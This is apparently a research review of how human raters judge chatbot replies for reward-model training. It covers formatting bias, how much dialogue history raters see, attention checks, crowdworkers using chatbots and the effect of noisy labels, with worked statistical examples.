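To find out whether raters value formatting because it helps or because it impresses them, researchers could make three versions of the same reply. One would have no bold text, another would bold the most important phrases, and the third would bold the same number of unimportant phrases. For the Edinburgh trip, the second version would bold the guesthouse with a ground-floor room, and the third might bold the word "charming". They would also randomly give raters a short or long version of the conversation.

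A separate group of people would use the replies to answer practical questions, such as where the user's father could stay. If useful bold text helps them answer faster or more accurately, raters have good reason to prefer it, and to prefer it more strongly after a long conversation if it saves more effort there. Useless bold text should help nobody, so if raters still choose it over the plain version, and do so more often after long conversations, they are using formatting as a shortcut.

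Another test would compare the choices of hurried raters and raters with unlimited time. If both groups prefer useful bold text but only the hurried group prefers useless bold text, lack of time is probably the reason. Some of the formatted replies should also contain a factual error, because researchers can't tell whether raters still notice differences in quality if all the replies are equally good.

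Bold text suits this experiment because a researcher can add it without changing a word, but tone is harder to change on its own. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) warns that applying one style to a chatbot can change other styles too, generally more in everyday conversation than in task-oriented dialogue. If a researcher asks a chatbot to rewrite a reply in a more confident tone, she has to check that it hasn't also lengthened the reply or removed a useful warning.

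Padding is easier to produce in bulk. *WarrantScore* (2026) tested automatic scoring methods on longer but nearly identical versions of 1,000 peer reviews, with lengths from 34 to 2,705 words. Similar material could show whether padding impresses human raters more when they have more to read.

The greatest obstacle may be the number of judgments needed. Suppose 60% of raters choose the formatted version of two equally good replies after a short conversation. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, about 200 judgments are enough to distinguish 60% from an even split. To detect a rise to 65% after a long conversation, researchers would need about 1,470 judgments at each length, and more if each person judges several pairs. If reading each 2,800-word comparison in full takes 12 minutes, the long conversations alone would require nearly 300 hours, about twice the 150 hours of human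 work in the study by Wen and colleagues.

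## Whether raters agree less on longer dialogues

Showing raters more of a conversation can raise or lower their agreement. Earlier messages often contain facts that the judgment depends on, and raters who don't see them have to guess. But each extra message takes time to read and may contradict something the user said elsewhere.

A made-up example shows how the two effects could combine. Suppose that one fact decides which reply is better, and that raters choose correctly 85% of the time if they notice it and 50% of the time if they don't. The last two turns contain the fact in 30% of conversations, and raters who see only those turns notice it 90% of the time when it is there. They will be right 59% of the time. If raters see ten turns that always contain the fact, and notice it 60% of the time, they will be right 71% of the time. If they see 40 turns and notice it only 20% of the time,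 they will be right 57% of the time, slightly less often than with two turns.

The best experiment on the amount of history covers only the short end of this range.

### The same replies with more or less history

In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) kept the replies fixed and changed how much of the earlier conversation raters could see. They took 40 dialogues from ReDial, a collection in which one person asks for a film and another plays the recommendation system. The dialogues typically had 10 or 11 messages, averaging 14 words each. They picked one of the recommender's replies from each dialogue and showed it to raters with the user message it answered and zero, three or seven earlier messages.

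Three crowdworkers judged whether each reply was relevant, meaning that the recommended film matched the user's request. In a separate task, three crowdworkers rated how useful the reply was to the user on a three-point scale. The usefulness raters also saw the user's next message, since a user can dislike a film that matches the request. All the crowdworkers judged single replies, so these aren't preference judgments.

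Agreement on relevance increased with the number of earlier messages, from a kappa of 0.53 with none to 0.61 with three and 0.70 with seven. Agreement on usefulness rose from 0.64 with none to 0.68 with three, then fell to 0.56 with seven.

The relevance result makes sense because users in these dialogues tend to say what they like near the beginning. If a user asks for "something else like that" and the recommender names a film, a rater who can't see the earlier messages doesn't know what "that" refers to. Siro and colleagues found that these raters tended to give the recommender the benefit of the doubt, calling more replies relevant than raters who had seen some history did. In a preference judgment, the same generosity would help both replies equally, so the rater would have to choose by something else, such as which reply is more detailed.

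Siro and colleagues attribute the fall in agreement on usefulness to conflicting evidence. Sometimes the recommender suggested a film the user had already mentioned or seen, and the user then replied that they intended to watch it. A rater who had seen only the user's next message would call the suggestion useful. With the whole history, one careful rater might mark it down for repetition while another went by the user's reaction.

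The amount of reading is a much less likely explanation. Going from three earlier messages to seven added about 56 words, which take an average reader 14 seconds. Even the longest relevance task had only about 126 words of dialogue, or 32 seconds of reading. Siro and colleagues paid $0.40 per task and say this came to about $14 an hour, so workers must have spent an average of 1.7 minutes on each task, enough time to read everything. The paper's introduction warns that very long dialogues can make ratings worse, but the "full" history here was only about 100 words, too few to test that warning.

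#### How much weight the numbers can bear

With only 40 replies, a kappa of about 0.6 has a standard error of roughly 0.1 for one pair of raters. Averaging over three raters reduces that error somewhat, but chance could still produce the gap between 0.68 and 0.56, and perhaps even the one between 0.53 and 0.70. Siro and colleagues report that every kappa was significantly better than chance agreement, but this doesn't show that the kappas differ from one another.

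Every condition used the same replies, so differences between conditions can't be explained by longer conversations having harder replies. The raters may not have been comparable, though, because each of the 78 workers could take part in up to three conditions and the paper doesn't describe assigning them at random. The experiment deliberately varied the length of the history, but it wasn't a fully randomised trial.

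#### Different histories, different answers

Raters who saw the same number of earlier messages agreed fairly well, but changing that number often changed the label. Siro and colleagues labeled each reply by majority vote of the three raters. For relevance, the labels given with three and with seven earlier messages matched on 68% of replies, and those given with none and with three matched on 59%. With only two possible labels, coin flips would have matched on about half.

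Siro and colleagues found that majority votes in the two conditions matched on 68% of replies. Suppose that raters in both conditions were aiming at the same answer and making independent mistakes, and that both labels were equally common. Kappas of 0.61 and 0.70 would then mean that individual raters gave the intended answer about 89% and 92% of the time, and majority votes of three such raters would match on about 95% of replies. So the extra history must have changed what many raters took to be the right answer. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that pairs of researchers agreed closely on criteria that other pairs didn't share.

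The usefulness labels changed even more. Labels given with no history matched those given with seven messages of history on only about 15% of replies, whereas labels chosen at random from three equally common options would match on a third. Random error alone wouldn't normally produce a rate that low, but a general shift along the scale could. That fits the finding that raters without history were more generous.

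Raters who saw more history presumably had a better idea of what the user wanted. Siro and colleagues couldn't check this, because they had no ratings from the ReDial users themselves.

### Replacing the history with a single message

In the second phase of the experiment, raters saw a short substitute for the earlier messages. One group saw the user's request, which a simple program found by searching the first three user messages for phrases such as "looking for" and "recommend me". Another group saw a summary by OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which had instructions to keep it under half the length of the dialogue. A third group saw GPT-4's one-sentence statement of what the user wanted.

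| Shown in addition to the exchange being judged | Kappa for relevance | Kappa for usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Seven earlier messages | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's own request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| A statement of the user's need by GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Raters agreed most on both questions when they saw the user's own request, which was a small fraction of the full dialogue. Siro and colleagues report that raters worked faster with the substitutes than with the full history. They conclude that a short, focused context can give labels as good as those from the whole dialogue.

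The results for GPT-4's texts are weaker than that conclusion suggests. Raters agreed slightly less when shown its statement of the user's need than when shown nothing in its place. Its summaries helped with relevance but not with usefulness. Siro and colleagues also had to discard and regenerate 15 summaries that left out too many of the films in the dialogue, and some raters complained that the summaries didn't convey the user's emotions.

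Raters who saw the user's request often agreed with each other, but Siro and colleagues acknowledge that the label they agreed on may not have been the most accurate. Their relevance labels matched those from the full-history group on 69.5% of replies, more than for the other two substitutes. For usefulness, the comparison was with the three-message group, and the summaries matched best, at 53%, against 47% for the user's request.

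The method also suits ReDial unusually well, because its users tend to keep the same preference throughout. In the conversation about Edinburgh, a program that selected the first message would omit the later remark that the user's father can't climb stairs. Raters would all see the same clear but incomplete request, and could easily agree on the third-floor guesthouse. Siro and colleagues recommend such simple rules only for conversations where the topic and preferences stay the same.

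#### What the user says next

A single later message can also change judgments. *Rethinking the Human-Centered Evaluation of Conversational Systems* (Siro, 2025) describes a related experiment in which crowdworkers scored replies from the same collection with or without the user's next message. They rated relevance, usefulness, interestingness and the quality of the explanation on a 100-level scale.

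In one example, a user wants a light but thought-provoking film similar to *Inception* or *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. The recommender suggests *The Matrix*, calling it delightful and heartwarming. Outsiders could reasonably disagree about whether this meets the request, since the two films named have little in common. The user then replies that this isn't what they had in mind and asks for films by Christopher Nolan. Raters who saw this reply gave the recommendation a lower score for usefulness.

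Siro reports that agreement rose when raters saw the next message, most clearly when the original request was vague or had several parts. Raters also better distinguished relevance from usefulness, which they had tended to treat as the same.

Raters comparing two finished conversations can see how the user responded to every reply except the last, which is one reason longer conversations could be easier to compare. Raters choosing between two final replies don't have this help, because they see no user reaction to either.

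Relying on the user's reaction is risky, though. If every rater adopts it, they will agree with one another, and they will often be right to adopt it when judging usefulness. But a user can warmly thank a chatbot for a false answer, and the raters would then agree because they had all made the same mistake.

### Early and late turns

Other evidence comes from conversations that grew in the ordinary way, so none of these studies varied length at random.

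Bai and colleagues (2022) provide some indirect evidence. Their reward models predicted crowdworkers' choices somewhat more accurately on the first turn than on later turns, where accuracy was nearly constant.

If crowdworkers had clicked at random more often as conversations went on, their choices would have become harder to predict. With a share *g* of random choices, the accuracy of a model that would otherwise reach *A* is

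$$A_g = (1 - g)A + \frac{g}{2}$$

A model that predicts 70% of considered choices would predict only 66% of all choices if one in five became a coin flip. Nearly constant accuracy is therefore some evidence that random clicking doesn't increase much after the first turn.

This result is weak evidence about third-party raters reading long transcripts, because these conversations were short and the crowdworkers had taken part in them. Their choices may also have become easier or harder to predict for reasons unrelated to attention, and these changes could have cancelled out.

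The flat line is also compatible with crowdworkers' growing reliance on surface cues. A reward model can learn that people prefer longer replies, for example, and it will then predict correctly whenever crowdworkers choose the longer reply. If they had replaced careful judgment with a simple rule, the model might have predicted their choices better. Agreement between crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers, which was 63% overall, would be a more direct check on quality, but Bai and colleagues don't break it down by turn.

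#### One judgment per turn or one per conversation

Smith and colleagues had people judge either each turn or a whole six-turn conversation, and in both cases measured how often the chatbot the researchers expected to be better won. A win rate doesn't measure agreement. If two chatbots each win half the time, raters may be guessing, or they may all agree on every comparison, with each chatbot giving the better reply in half of them.

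When raters judge a conversation turn by turn, their choices can be combined by counting which chatbot won more turns. Doing this for the five turns after the opening one in each conversation raised the dialogue-tuned chatbot's win rate against the Reddit-trained one from 82% to 93%. The same method raised the win rate from 67% to 74% in a comparison between chatbots that differed only in whether they had a minimum reply length.

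If the five choices had been independent, with the same chance of winning each time, the figures would have risen to 96% and 80%. They rose by less, probably because the same person made all five choices in one conversation about one subject. Still, longer conversations can make a comparison between chatbots more reliable if people judge as they go, because each turn adds a choice.

Raters who give one verdict at the end may not weigh every turn equally. In one experiment by Smith and colleagues, participants marked each reply as they talked to a single chatbot, then scored the whole conversation from 1 to 5. The researchers fitted a regression that predicted the final score from these marks, and later turns generally had larger coefficients. They suggest that participants may have remembered the most recent turns better.

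Participants may also have had good reasons for giving later turns more weight, since the opening ones were mostly greetings. But if the ending counts for more even in a six-turn conversation, a single score for a 50-turn conversation may reflect little of its middle. Two raters could agree on that score because they both remember the same ending.

In a third comparison, between two chatbots that differed mainly in size, whole-dialogue methods worked slightly better than turn-by-turn choices. The larger chatbot won 56% of side-by-side comparisons of whole conversations with people. When participants chose turn by turn, it won more turns than the smaller one in only 49% of conversations. Small differences may become visible only over several turns, but the gap between 49% and 56% is too small to establish this on its own.

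#### A recent dataset of "long" dialogues

More recent data doesn't necessarily involve much more text. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) presents UPHELD, a dataset whose full name includes the words "Long Dialogues" but whose conversations average 11.3 turns. Professional writers composed the conversations, which cover everyday tasks such as choosing a phone or following a recipe. At each turn, raters saw the conversation so far, the writer's next message and an alternative, usually from a language model. They judged how closely the alternative matched the writer's message in content and style, and whether it was a reasonable continuation.

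The history averaged 560 characters, or roughly 95 words, about the same as the longest history in the film recommendation experiment. Subasic and colleagues chose this length deliberately, arguing that conversations between people rarely go beyond 20 turns and that some artificial datasets exaggerate their length. That may be a good reason to study short dialogues, but the results can't show how raters judge transcripts that are thousands of words long.

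Five raters labelled each alternative, and average kappa was 0.33. All five gave the same label in about a quarter of cases. Agreement was highest for two alternatives that Subasic and colleagues had included as checks, a message chosen at random and a reworded version of the writer's own message. These are easy to judge because the first has nothing to do with the conversation and the second means the same as the original. Agreement was lower for the language models' replies and similar across models. Agreement can therefore depend a great deal on how obvious the answer is.

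Subasic and colleagues also found in a pilot study that raters had trouble ranking two reasonable replies consistently. Forcing a choice would have added noise and lowered agreement, so they asked only whether a reply was reasonable. Preference judgments require raters to make that choice. As chatbots improve, more comparisons will involve two reasonable replies, so agreement could fall even if transcripts stay the same length.

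### How agreement can hide mistakes

Even a large experiment with long transcripts could be misleading if it measured only agreement. Imagine that two careful raters each choose the better of two replies 75% of the time. Assume also that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one rater doesn't make a mistake by the other on the same comparison any more likely. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

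$$0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$$

Now suppose the transcripts become longer, and each rater flips a coin on 40% of the comparisons. Each is now right 65% of the time (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5), and their agreement falls to 54.5%. To detect this fall with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 590 comparisons at each length, with two raters judging every comparison.

Suppose instead that on those 40% of comparisons, each rater chooses the reply with more bold text. If bold text appears in the better reply half the time, this rule is as inaccurate as a coin, and each rater is again right 65% of the time. But the raters now make more of their mistakes on the same comparisons:

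- When the better reply has more bold text, each rater is right 85% of the time (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 1), and they agree on 74.5% of comparisons.
- When the worse reply has more bold text, each rater is right 45% of the time (0.6 × 0.75), and they agree on 50.5%.

The average is 62.5%, the same as for two careful raters. Accuracy has fallen by ten percentage points without any change in agreement.

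This calculation assumes the raters take the shortcut independently, so one may use it on a comparison that the other judges carefully. If both use it on the same comparisons, perhaps because those have the longest transcripts, they always agree on that 40%, and their overall agreement rises to 77.5%.

All these results follow from one formula. Let *p* be the share of raters who would get a particular comparison right, and let *p̄* be its average over all comparisons. If raters don't influence one another, then

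$$\text{agreement} = \bar{p}^{\,2} + (1 - \bar{p})^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

The first two terms depend only on average accuracy. The last term grows when raters tend to get the same comparisons right and the same ones wrong. This can happen because they use the same shortcut or lack the same information, such as when nobody has read the message about the father. Real comparisons also vary in difficulty, so even careful raters would probably agree more often than the 62.5% in this example, where every comparison is equally hard for them.

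Developers often collect several judgments and take the majority vote, but this works much better against random errors than against shared ones:

| How raters judge | Accuracy of one rater | Agreement between two | Accuracy of a majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carefully every time | 75% | 62.5% | 90% |
| Coin flips on 40% of comparisons | 65% | 54.5% | 76% |
| Bold text on 40%, chosen separately by each rater | 65% | 62.5% | 69% |
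| Bold text on the same 40% for all raters | 65% | 77.5% | 74% |

A developer who judged these four groups by agreement alone would hire the raters in the last row over the careful ones. The 63% agreement that Bai and colleagues reported would fit the first and third rows equally well.

Adding still more raters corrects the errors caused by coin flips. A majority of 101 people who each flip a coin on 40% of comparisons would be right more than 99% of the time. A majority of 101 raters like those in the third row would be right only 58% of the time, less often than a single rater. When the worse reply has more bold text, only 45% of these raters choose correctly, so adding raters makes the majority more likely to choose the wrong reply.

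## What attention checks can and cannot detect

Adding raters doesn't correct mistakes that most of them share, so developers also try to identify raters who aren't reading. They can put attention checks among the real items, or record how long a rater spends on each page and how far they scroll. Survey researchers developed most of these methods for questionnaires, which usually contain much less text than a long transcript.

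### Hidden instructions

*Instructional manipulation checks* (Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko, 2009) tested a check that looked like an ordinary question about sports, but the text with it told people to ignore the question and click the title instead. Anyone who ticked a sport had missed or disregarded the instruction. On a paper version, 28.7% of people with no plans to study psychology failed, compared with 14.0% of a similar group who worked under supervision.

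In a later experiment, 46% of 213 participants failed the attention check. Before the check, they read a scenario of about 95 words in which they bought a soda on the beach. The two versions differed only in whether the soda came from a fancy resort or a run-down grocery store. Earlier research had found that people would pay more at the resort.

Across the whole sample, Oppenheimer and colleagues found no significant difference between what people would pay at the resort and at the store. But people who passed the check would pay an average of $3.04 at the resort and $2.05 at the store. Those who failed would pay an average of $2.43 and $3.05, and their answers varied so much that this reversal could easily be due to chance. Excluding almost half the sample therefore seems to have revealed an effect that careless answers had obscured. However, the resort's effect didn't differ significantly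 between people who passed and people who failed, which weakens this evidence.

A rater can pass this kind of check by reading one paragraph of instructions. If the paragraph comes before a 20-turn transcript, she can skip most of the transcript without anyone noticing.

### Other checks and the failures they detect

Some survey questions simply tell people which answer to select. Kung et al. (2018) report that these have been very successful at screening out careless respondents. But the instruction takes up one line, so it has the same weakness as a hidden instruction when the real task is to read thousands of words. Other checks come closer to testing whether a rater has read the transcript:

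| Check | Failure it can detect | Who can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a known answer | Random clicking, or missing the fact that decides the answer | Someone who spots the worse reply at a glance |
| Repeated comparison | Random clicking | Someone who always chooses the longer reply |
| Question about the transcript | Skipping or forgetting a particular passage | Someone who read that passage and little else |
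| Minimum time | Finishing too fast to have read the text | Someone who leaves the page open |
| Scroll or mouse record | Never uncovering part of the text | Someone who moves past the text without reading it |

If a comparison with a known answer is meant to test whether raters read the history, the answer must depend on the history. A suitable item for the Edinburgh conversation would pair two similar replies, one recommending the third-floor guesthouse and the other a ground-floor room. Even then, a rater who missed the message about the user's father would choose correctly about half the time.

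Someone who clicks at random will contradict herself on about half of repeated comparisons. A careful rater may also change her mind if the replies are almost equally good. Someone who always picks the reply with more bold text will never contradict herself. Oppenheimer and colleagues found a related sign of carelessness in a questionnaire about how much people enjoy thinking. Some items were worded positively and others negatively, so answers to the two sets should be negatively correlated. The correlation was −0.57 among people who passed the hidden-instruction check and −0.28 among those who failed.

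*No Harm in Checking* (2018) argues for asking participants factual questions about the material in an experiment. For a transcript, one such question might be why the user wants to avoid stairs. This tests whether a rater remembers the reason, but not whether she used it when choosing between the replies.

Time and mouse records don't interrupt the rater, but researchers have to choose a cut-off. De Langis and colleagues discarded trials in which raters had read less than 10% of the words, which removed 1.9% of trials. At that cut-off, a rater could read 36 words of an average 356-word item and still pass. A much higher cut-off would also remove some sensible judgments because, as De Langis and colleagues point out, a rater may need to read very little if one reply is excessively wordy.

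### Passing a check and missing the middle

Suppose a rater reads 9 of the 20 turns in a transcript. She then answers a question with four options about one turn, which the developer picked at random. There is a 55% chance that she skipped that turn, and if she did, she has a 75% chance of guessing wrong:

$$P(\text{wrong answer}) = 0.55 \times 0.75 = 0.41$$

A single question would therefore miss most raters like her. If the developer asks one question about each of five transcripts, 93% of such raters will get at least one wrong. But careful readers also forget things. If they get 10% of the questions wrong, 41% of them will get at least one of the five wrong too.

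The table shows what happens under different rules if one in five raters skims like this, the rest read carefully, and the questions are independent.

| Rule for excluding a rater | Skimmers removed | Careful readers removed | Skimmers among those who remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusions | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| One wrong answer out of five | 93% | 41% | 3% |
| Two wrong answers out of five | 68% | 8% | 8% |
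| Three wrong answers out of ten | 85% | 7% | 4% |

The strictest rule excludes more careful readers than skimmers, because the pool had four times as many careful readers. Asking ten questions separates the groups better, but at one question per transcript, a rater would have to read ten transcripts of 2,800 words, which takes about two hours. A developer who wants to screen raters quickly would have to ask several questions about each transcript.

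Which part of the transcript a question covers matters as much as the number of questions. If a rater reads only the first five turns and the last four, she will always pass a question about the opening message, but she will fail a question about one of the 11 turns in between 75% of the time. To find out whether raters skip the middle, a developer therefore has to ask about it. But not every question should come from there, or raters may learn to look for answers in those turns and neglect the rest.

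The answer also has to be hard to guess. If someone who skipped the turn can answer correctly 40% of the time, the chance of catching the rater in the first example falls from 41% to 33%. Chatbots often repeat what the user has told them, so a later turn may reveal the answer. Researchers could test for this by showing people the transcript without the relevant turn and asking them the question.

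Comparisons with known answers need even more items because they have only two options, so a rater who missed the deciding fact will still guess correctly half the time. If that fact appears in a random turn, a rater who reads 9 of 20 turns will choose wrongly 27.5% of the time. Five comparisons would catch 80% of these raters at least once. The comparisons are still worth including because they test the judgment the developer is paying for rather than memory for details.

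### How checks affect raters

An attention check can change the behaviour a researcher is trying to measure. Hauser and Schwarz argue in *It's a Trap! Instructional Manipulation Checks Prompt Systematic Thinking on "Tricky" Tasks* that hidden instructions teach people to look for tricks, which makes them think more systematically about later questions that seem tricky.

Ordinary survey questions may be less sensitive to an earlier attention check. Hauser et al. (2016) studied questions whose answers shift with context, in some cases because respondents satisfice. Answering a hidden-instruction check first didn't change the size of these shifts.

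Neither result shows what would happen with long transcripts. A rater who expects a question about a random turn would probably read more of the middle. That would help a developer who wants better data, but it would mislead a researcher studying how raters normally read. The rater might also memorise dates and prices instead of thinking about which reply is better.

Questions about the content of replies can also penalise people who read efficiently. If the first sentence of one reply recommends a guesthouse that clearly doesn't suit the user, a rater can soundly reject that reply without reading the rest. She will then probably fail a question about its final paragraph.

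If people forget more of a longer transcript, attention checks will wrongly exclude more careful readers. Suppose careful readers miss 20% of the questions instead of 10%. A rule that excludes anyone who gets at least two of five questions wrong would then exclude 26% of them rather than 8%. Letting raters look back at the transcript would reduce this problem, but it would also let skimmers search for the answers.

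Excluding people who fail attention checks can change which kinds of people supply the preferences. In the soda experiment, people who failed the check reported enjoying thinking less than those who passed, although their inconsistent answers make this comparison doubtful. The two groups did not differ reliably in age or gender. Language may matter more. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Litman's finding that some apparent bots were people abroad who spoke little or no English. A developer has good reason to exclude someone who can't understand the transcript. But a strict check might also remove slower readers who would have preferred plainer replies, and the developer needs their preferences if such people use the chatbot.

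### Whether to exclude people who fail

The main argument for excluding inattentive respondents is that their careless answers make real differences harder to detect. Berinsky, Margolis and colleagues (2021) note in *Using screeners to measure respondent attention on self-administered surveys* that these respondents weaken correlations and make null results more likely.

Exclusion is riskier in an experiment on length itself. Suppose 80% of raters read short transcripts carefully but only 50% read long ones carefully. Careful raters choose the better reply 75% of the time, and the others 50% of the time. Average accuracy is then 70% for short transcripts and 62.5% for long ones. If a perfect check removed everyone who hadn't read carefully, accuracy would be 75% in both groups, and length would appear to do no harm because the check had removed the raters affected by it.

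Researchers can avoid this by giving everyone the same check before assigning them to short or long transcripts, and keeping everyone they assigned. They can also report results with and without exclusions. A developer who only wants good training data has less need to keep careless judgments, but should still count how many judgments each exclusion rule removes at each length.

Another option is to make people try again. Oppenheimer and colleagues tested this with 144 new participants, putting the hidden instruction at the start. Of the 50 people who failed, 35 passed on the second try and the rest within five tries. When these 50 then read the soda scenario, they would pay $3.23 at the resort and $2.13 at the store, much like everyone else. This suggests that they had failed because they weren't reading closely, and that a prompt was enough to make them read a short scenario, though it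 might not keep someone attentive for a whole transcript.

Developers may be able to use fewer checks on people who have already proved reliable. Hata and colleagues recommend fewer checks and more tolerance of occasional errors for the image-labelling workers who stayed accurate for months. But those workers' tasks were much shorter than judging a long transcript.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

Attention checks work on the assumption that only someone who has read the text can answer correctly. Language models now make that assumption unsafe. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials. It also answered comprehension questions about short scenarios. Correct answers to similar checks on a transcript might therefore come from a language model rather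 than from a person who had read it.

#### How common this is

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing a survey's checks is much easier than operating undetected on a recruitment platform, which can track accounts and devices over time. They also distinguish automated agents from people who use a language model to help with their answers. (One of them works for Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, and another used to advise it.)

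Estimates of how many AI agents are taking surveys vary widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covers 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Its detection test flagged 11–16% of responses from Mechanical Turk and at most 1% from any other platform. The flagged responses looked more like those of older, simpler bots than those of language models. Differences in human answer quality between types of platform were several times larger than the effect of agents.

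Prolific funded that study and created its detection tool. In a trial described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the tool correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. But Westwood pointed out that outside researchers can't check the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives much higher figures. Between 6% and 41% of online participants failed its tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people who took them in person. If the tests caught every agent and wrongly flagged 2.4% of people online, agents would make up about 4% to 40% of participants. The actual share could be lower, since people working unsupervised at home may fail more often than people in a laboratory. The two studies differ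 too much to support a single estimate.

People who use a chatbot for help may be a more immediate problem for rating projects. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts of up to about 400 words, and estimated that workers had used language models for 33–46% of the 46 summaries. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with 168 Prolific workers, put the figure at about a third.

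For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey in 2025 and flagged participants who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. The flagged share was 8% on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin couldn't confirm who had used a language model, and some participants may have admitted it by clicking carelessly.

Only 67.4% of the people Xu and Malkin flagged passed a simple comprehension question, compared with 90.9% of the others. Current chatbots answer that question easily, so Xu and Malkin suspect that the flagged participants used AI for written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves. The gap may also partly reflect differences between platforms, because 41 of the 46 people flagged came from Mechanical Turk. The flagged participants weren't significantly faster than the others. Their median time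 was about 10 minutes, compared with 6, so a minimum-time filter would have missed most of them.

#### Whether long texts make it more likely

A long transcript gives raters more reason to use a chatbot. In well under a minute, a rater can paste in 2,800 words and ask which reply is better, instead of reading for 12 minutes. The review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts text-heavy tasks in its highest risk category.

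Xu and Malkin, in the only direct comparison of lengths, found no such increase. They flagged one of 50 people in a ten-minute survey and four of 50 in the five-minute version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The longer survey mostly added questions rather than long passages to read, and pay rose in proportion to the time. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about raters who earn a fixed fee per comparison and could skip most of the reading by asking a chatbot.

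Chatbot use may also be harder to detect in preference judgments than in writing tasks. Veselovsky and colleagues trained a program to recognise AI-written summaries, but a rater who only clicks on the preferred reply leaves no text to analyse. Recording when raters copy text can help, though it would miss someone who photographs the screen.

Using a chatbot could even increase agreement between raters. Take the two careful raters from the earlier example, who are each right 75% of the time and agree on 62.5% of comparisons. Suppose each now uses the same chatbot's answer on a random 30% of comparisons. The chatbot is also right 75% of the time, its errors are unrelated to theirs, and it always gives the same answer to the same comparison. Both raters will use its answer on 9% of comparisons, so they will always agree on those. Their overall agreement rises to 66%, although neither has become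 more accurate. Some of the human preferences the developer pays for would also be the chatbot's.

#### Prevention

Simple measures reduce language model use without eliminating it. Veselovsky and colleagues randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to different instructions and obstacles. Asking workers directly not to use language models, and showing the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy it, lowered estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. But among summaries that appeared to be human-written, those from workers who were asked directly kept fewer of the abstract's key terms. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used a language model wasn't reliable, since only 11 of the 31 with the clearest signs of use admitted it.

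Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants to avoid AI and flagged none of them. They flagged only four in the group that didn't get this request, so the difference could be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting instead. At least 27.5% of those participants may still have used a language model, and 29.4% gave very poor answers, such as replying "yes" to a question that called for an explanation. Similarly, a rater who can't paste a long transcript into a chatbot may choose a reply without reading the transcript.

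## What length-related errors do to reward models and how to reduce them

Attention checks catch only some careless judgments, and the rest end up in the reward model's training data. How much harm they do depends on whether the mistakes are random or tend to favour the same kind of reply.

### Random mistakes

Training a reward model means running the Bradley–Terry formula in reverse, from choices to scores. If a share *p* of raters choose a reply, the score gap that best fits their choices is

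$$\Delta r = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

When 90% of careful raters prefer a reply, the gap is 2.20. Now suppose that carelessness flips a share *e* of the labels at random. The reply then wins a share

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

of the comparisons. With *p* at 0.9 and *e* at 0.2, that share is 0.74 and the gap is only 1.05. Raters who click at random on 40% of comparisons cause exactly this flip rate, because half of their random clicks happen to be right.

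When raters make more errors on long conversations, the reward model still scores the better reply higher, but by a smaller margin than in short ones. If raters flip 5% of labels on short conversations and 20% on long ones, the same difference in quality produces a score gap of 1.82 points in a short conversation and 1.05 in a long one. The language model would then gain less reward for improving its replies in long conversations.

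A rater who skims may still notice a glaring mistake, which random flipping doesn't allow for. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates noisy raters by dividing every score gap by the same number, as if all the replies were closer in quality than they really are. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) also makes mistakes more likely on close comparisons, and cites psychological research for this choice. The two kinds of noise differ most when one reply is obviously better:

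| Share of careful raters who prefer the better reply | After flipping 20% of labels | After halving every score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 55% |
| 90% | 74% | 75% |
| 99% | 79% | 91% |

A developer could plant obviously bad replies in long transcripts to see which column the raters resemble. If the raters miss a fifth of these replies, they are probably clicking without reading.

Reward models trained on noisy labels behave much as the formula predicts. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets. Their reward models, which had 350 million to 7 billion parameters, kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy, but the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, as they should if the gaps are shrinking.

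Wu (2026) repeated the test on Bai and colleagues' data in *Aligning to Illusions*. To halve the average score gap, Wu had to flip about 16% of labels for a small reward model and 33% for a larger one. The formula gives 25% for very close comparisons and 19% for those that 90% of careful raters would agree on. Flipping 10% of labels lowered the small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who monitored accuracy alone would probably not notice the flipped labels.

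More data can compensate for random flips, but the amount needed rises quickly with the flip rate. Flipping a fraction *e* of the labels multiplies the better reply's lead over an even split by 1 − 2*e*, so a developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many comparisons to detect the lead. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 6.3 times as many at 30%. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), simulated noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. Reward models still improved with scale in about the same way, though the fit was looser, and the researchers suspect that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

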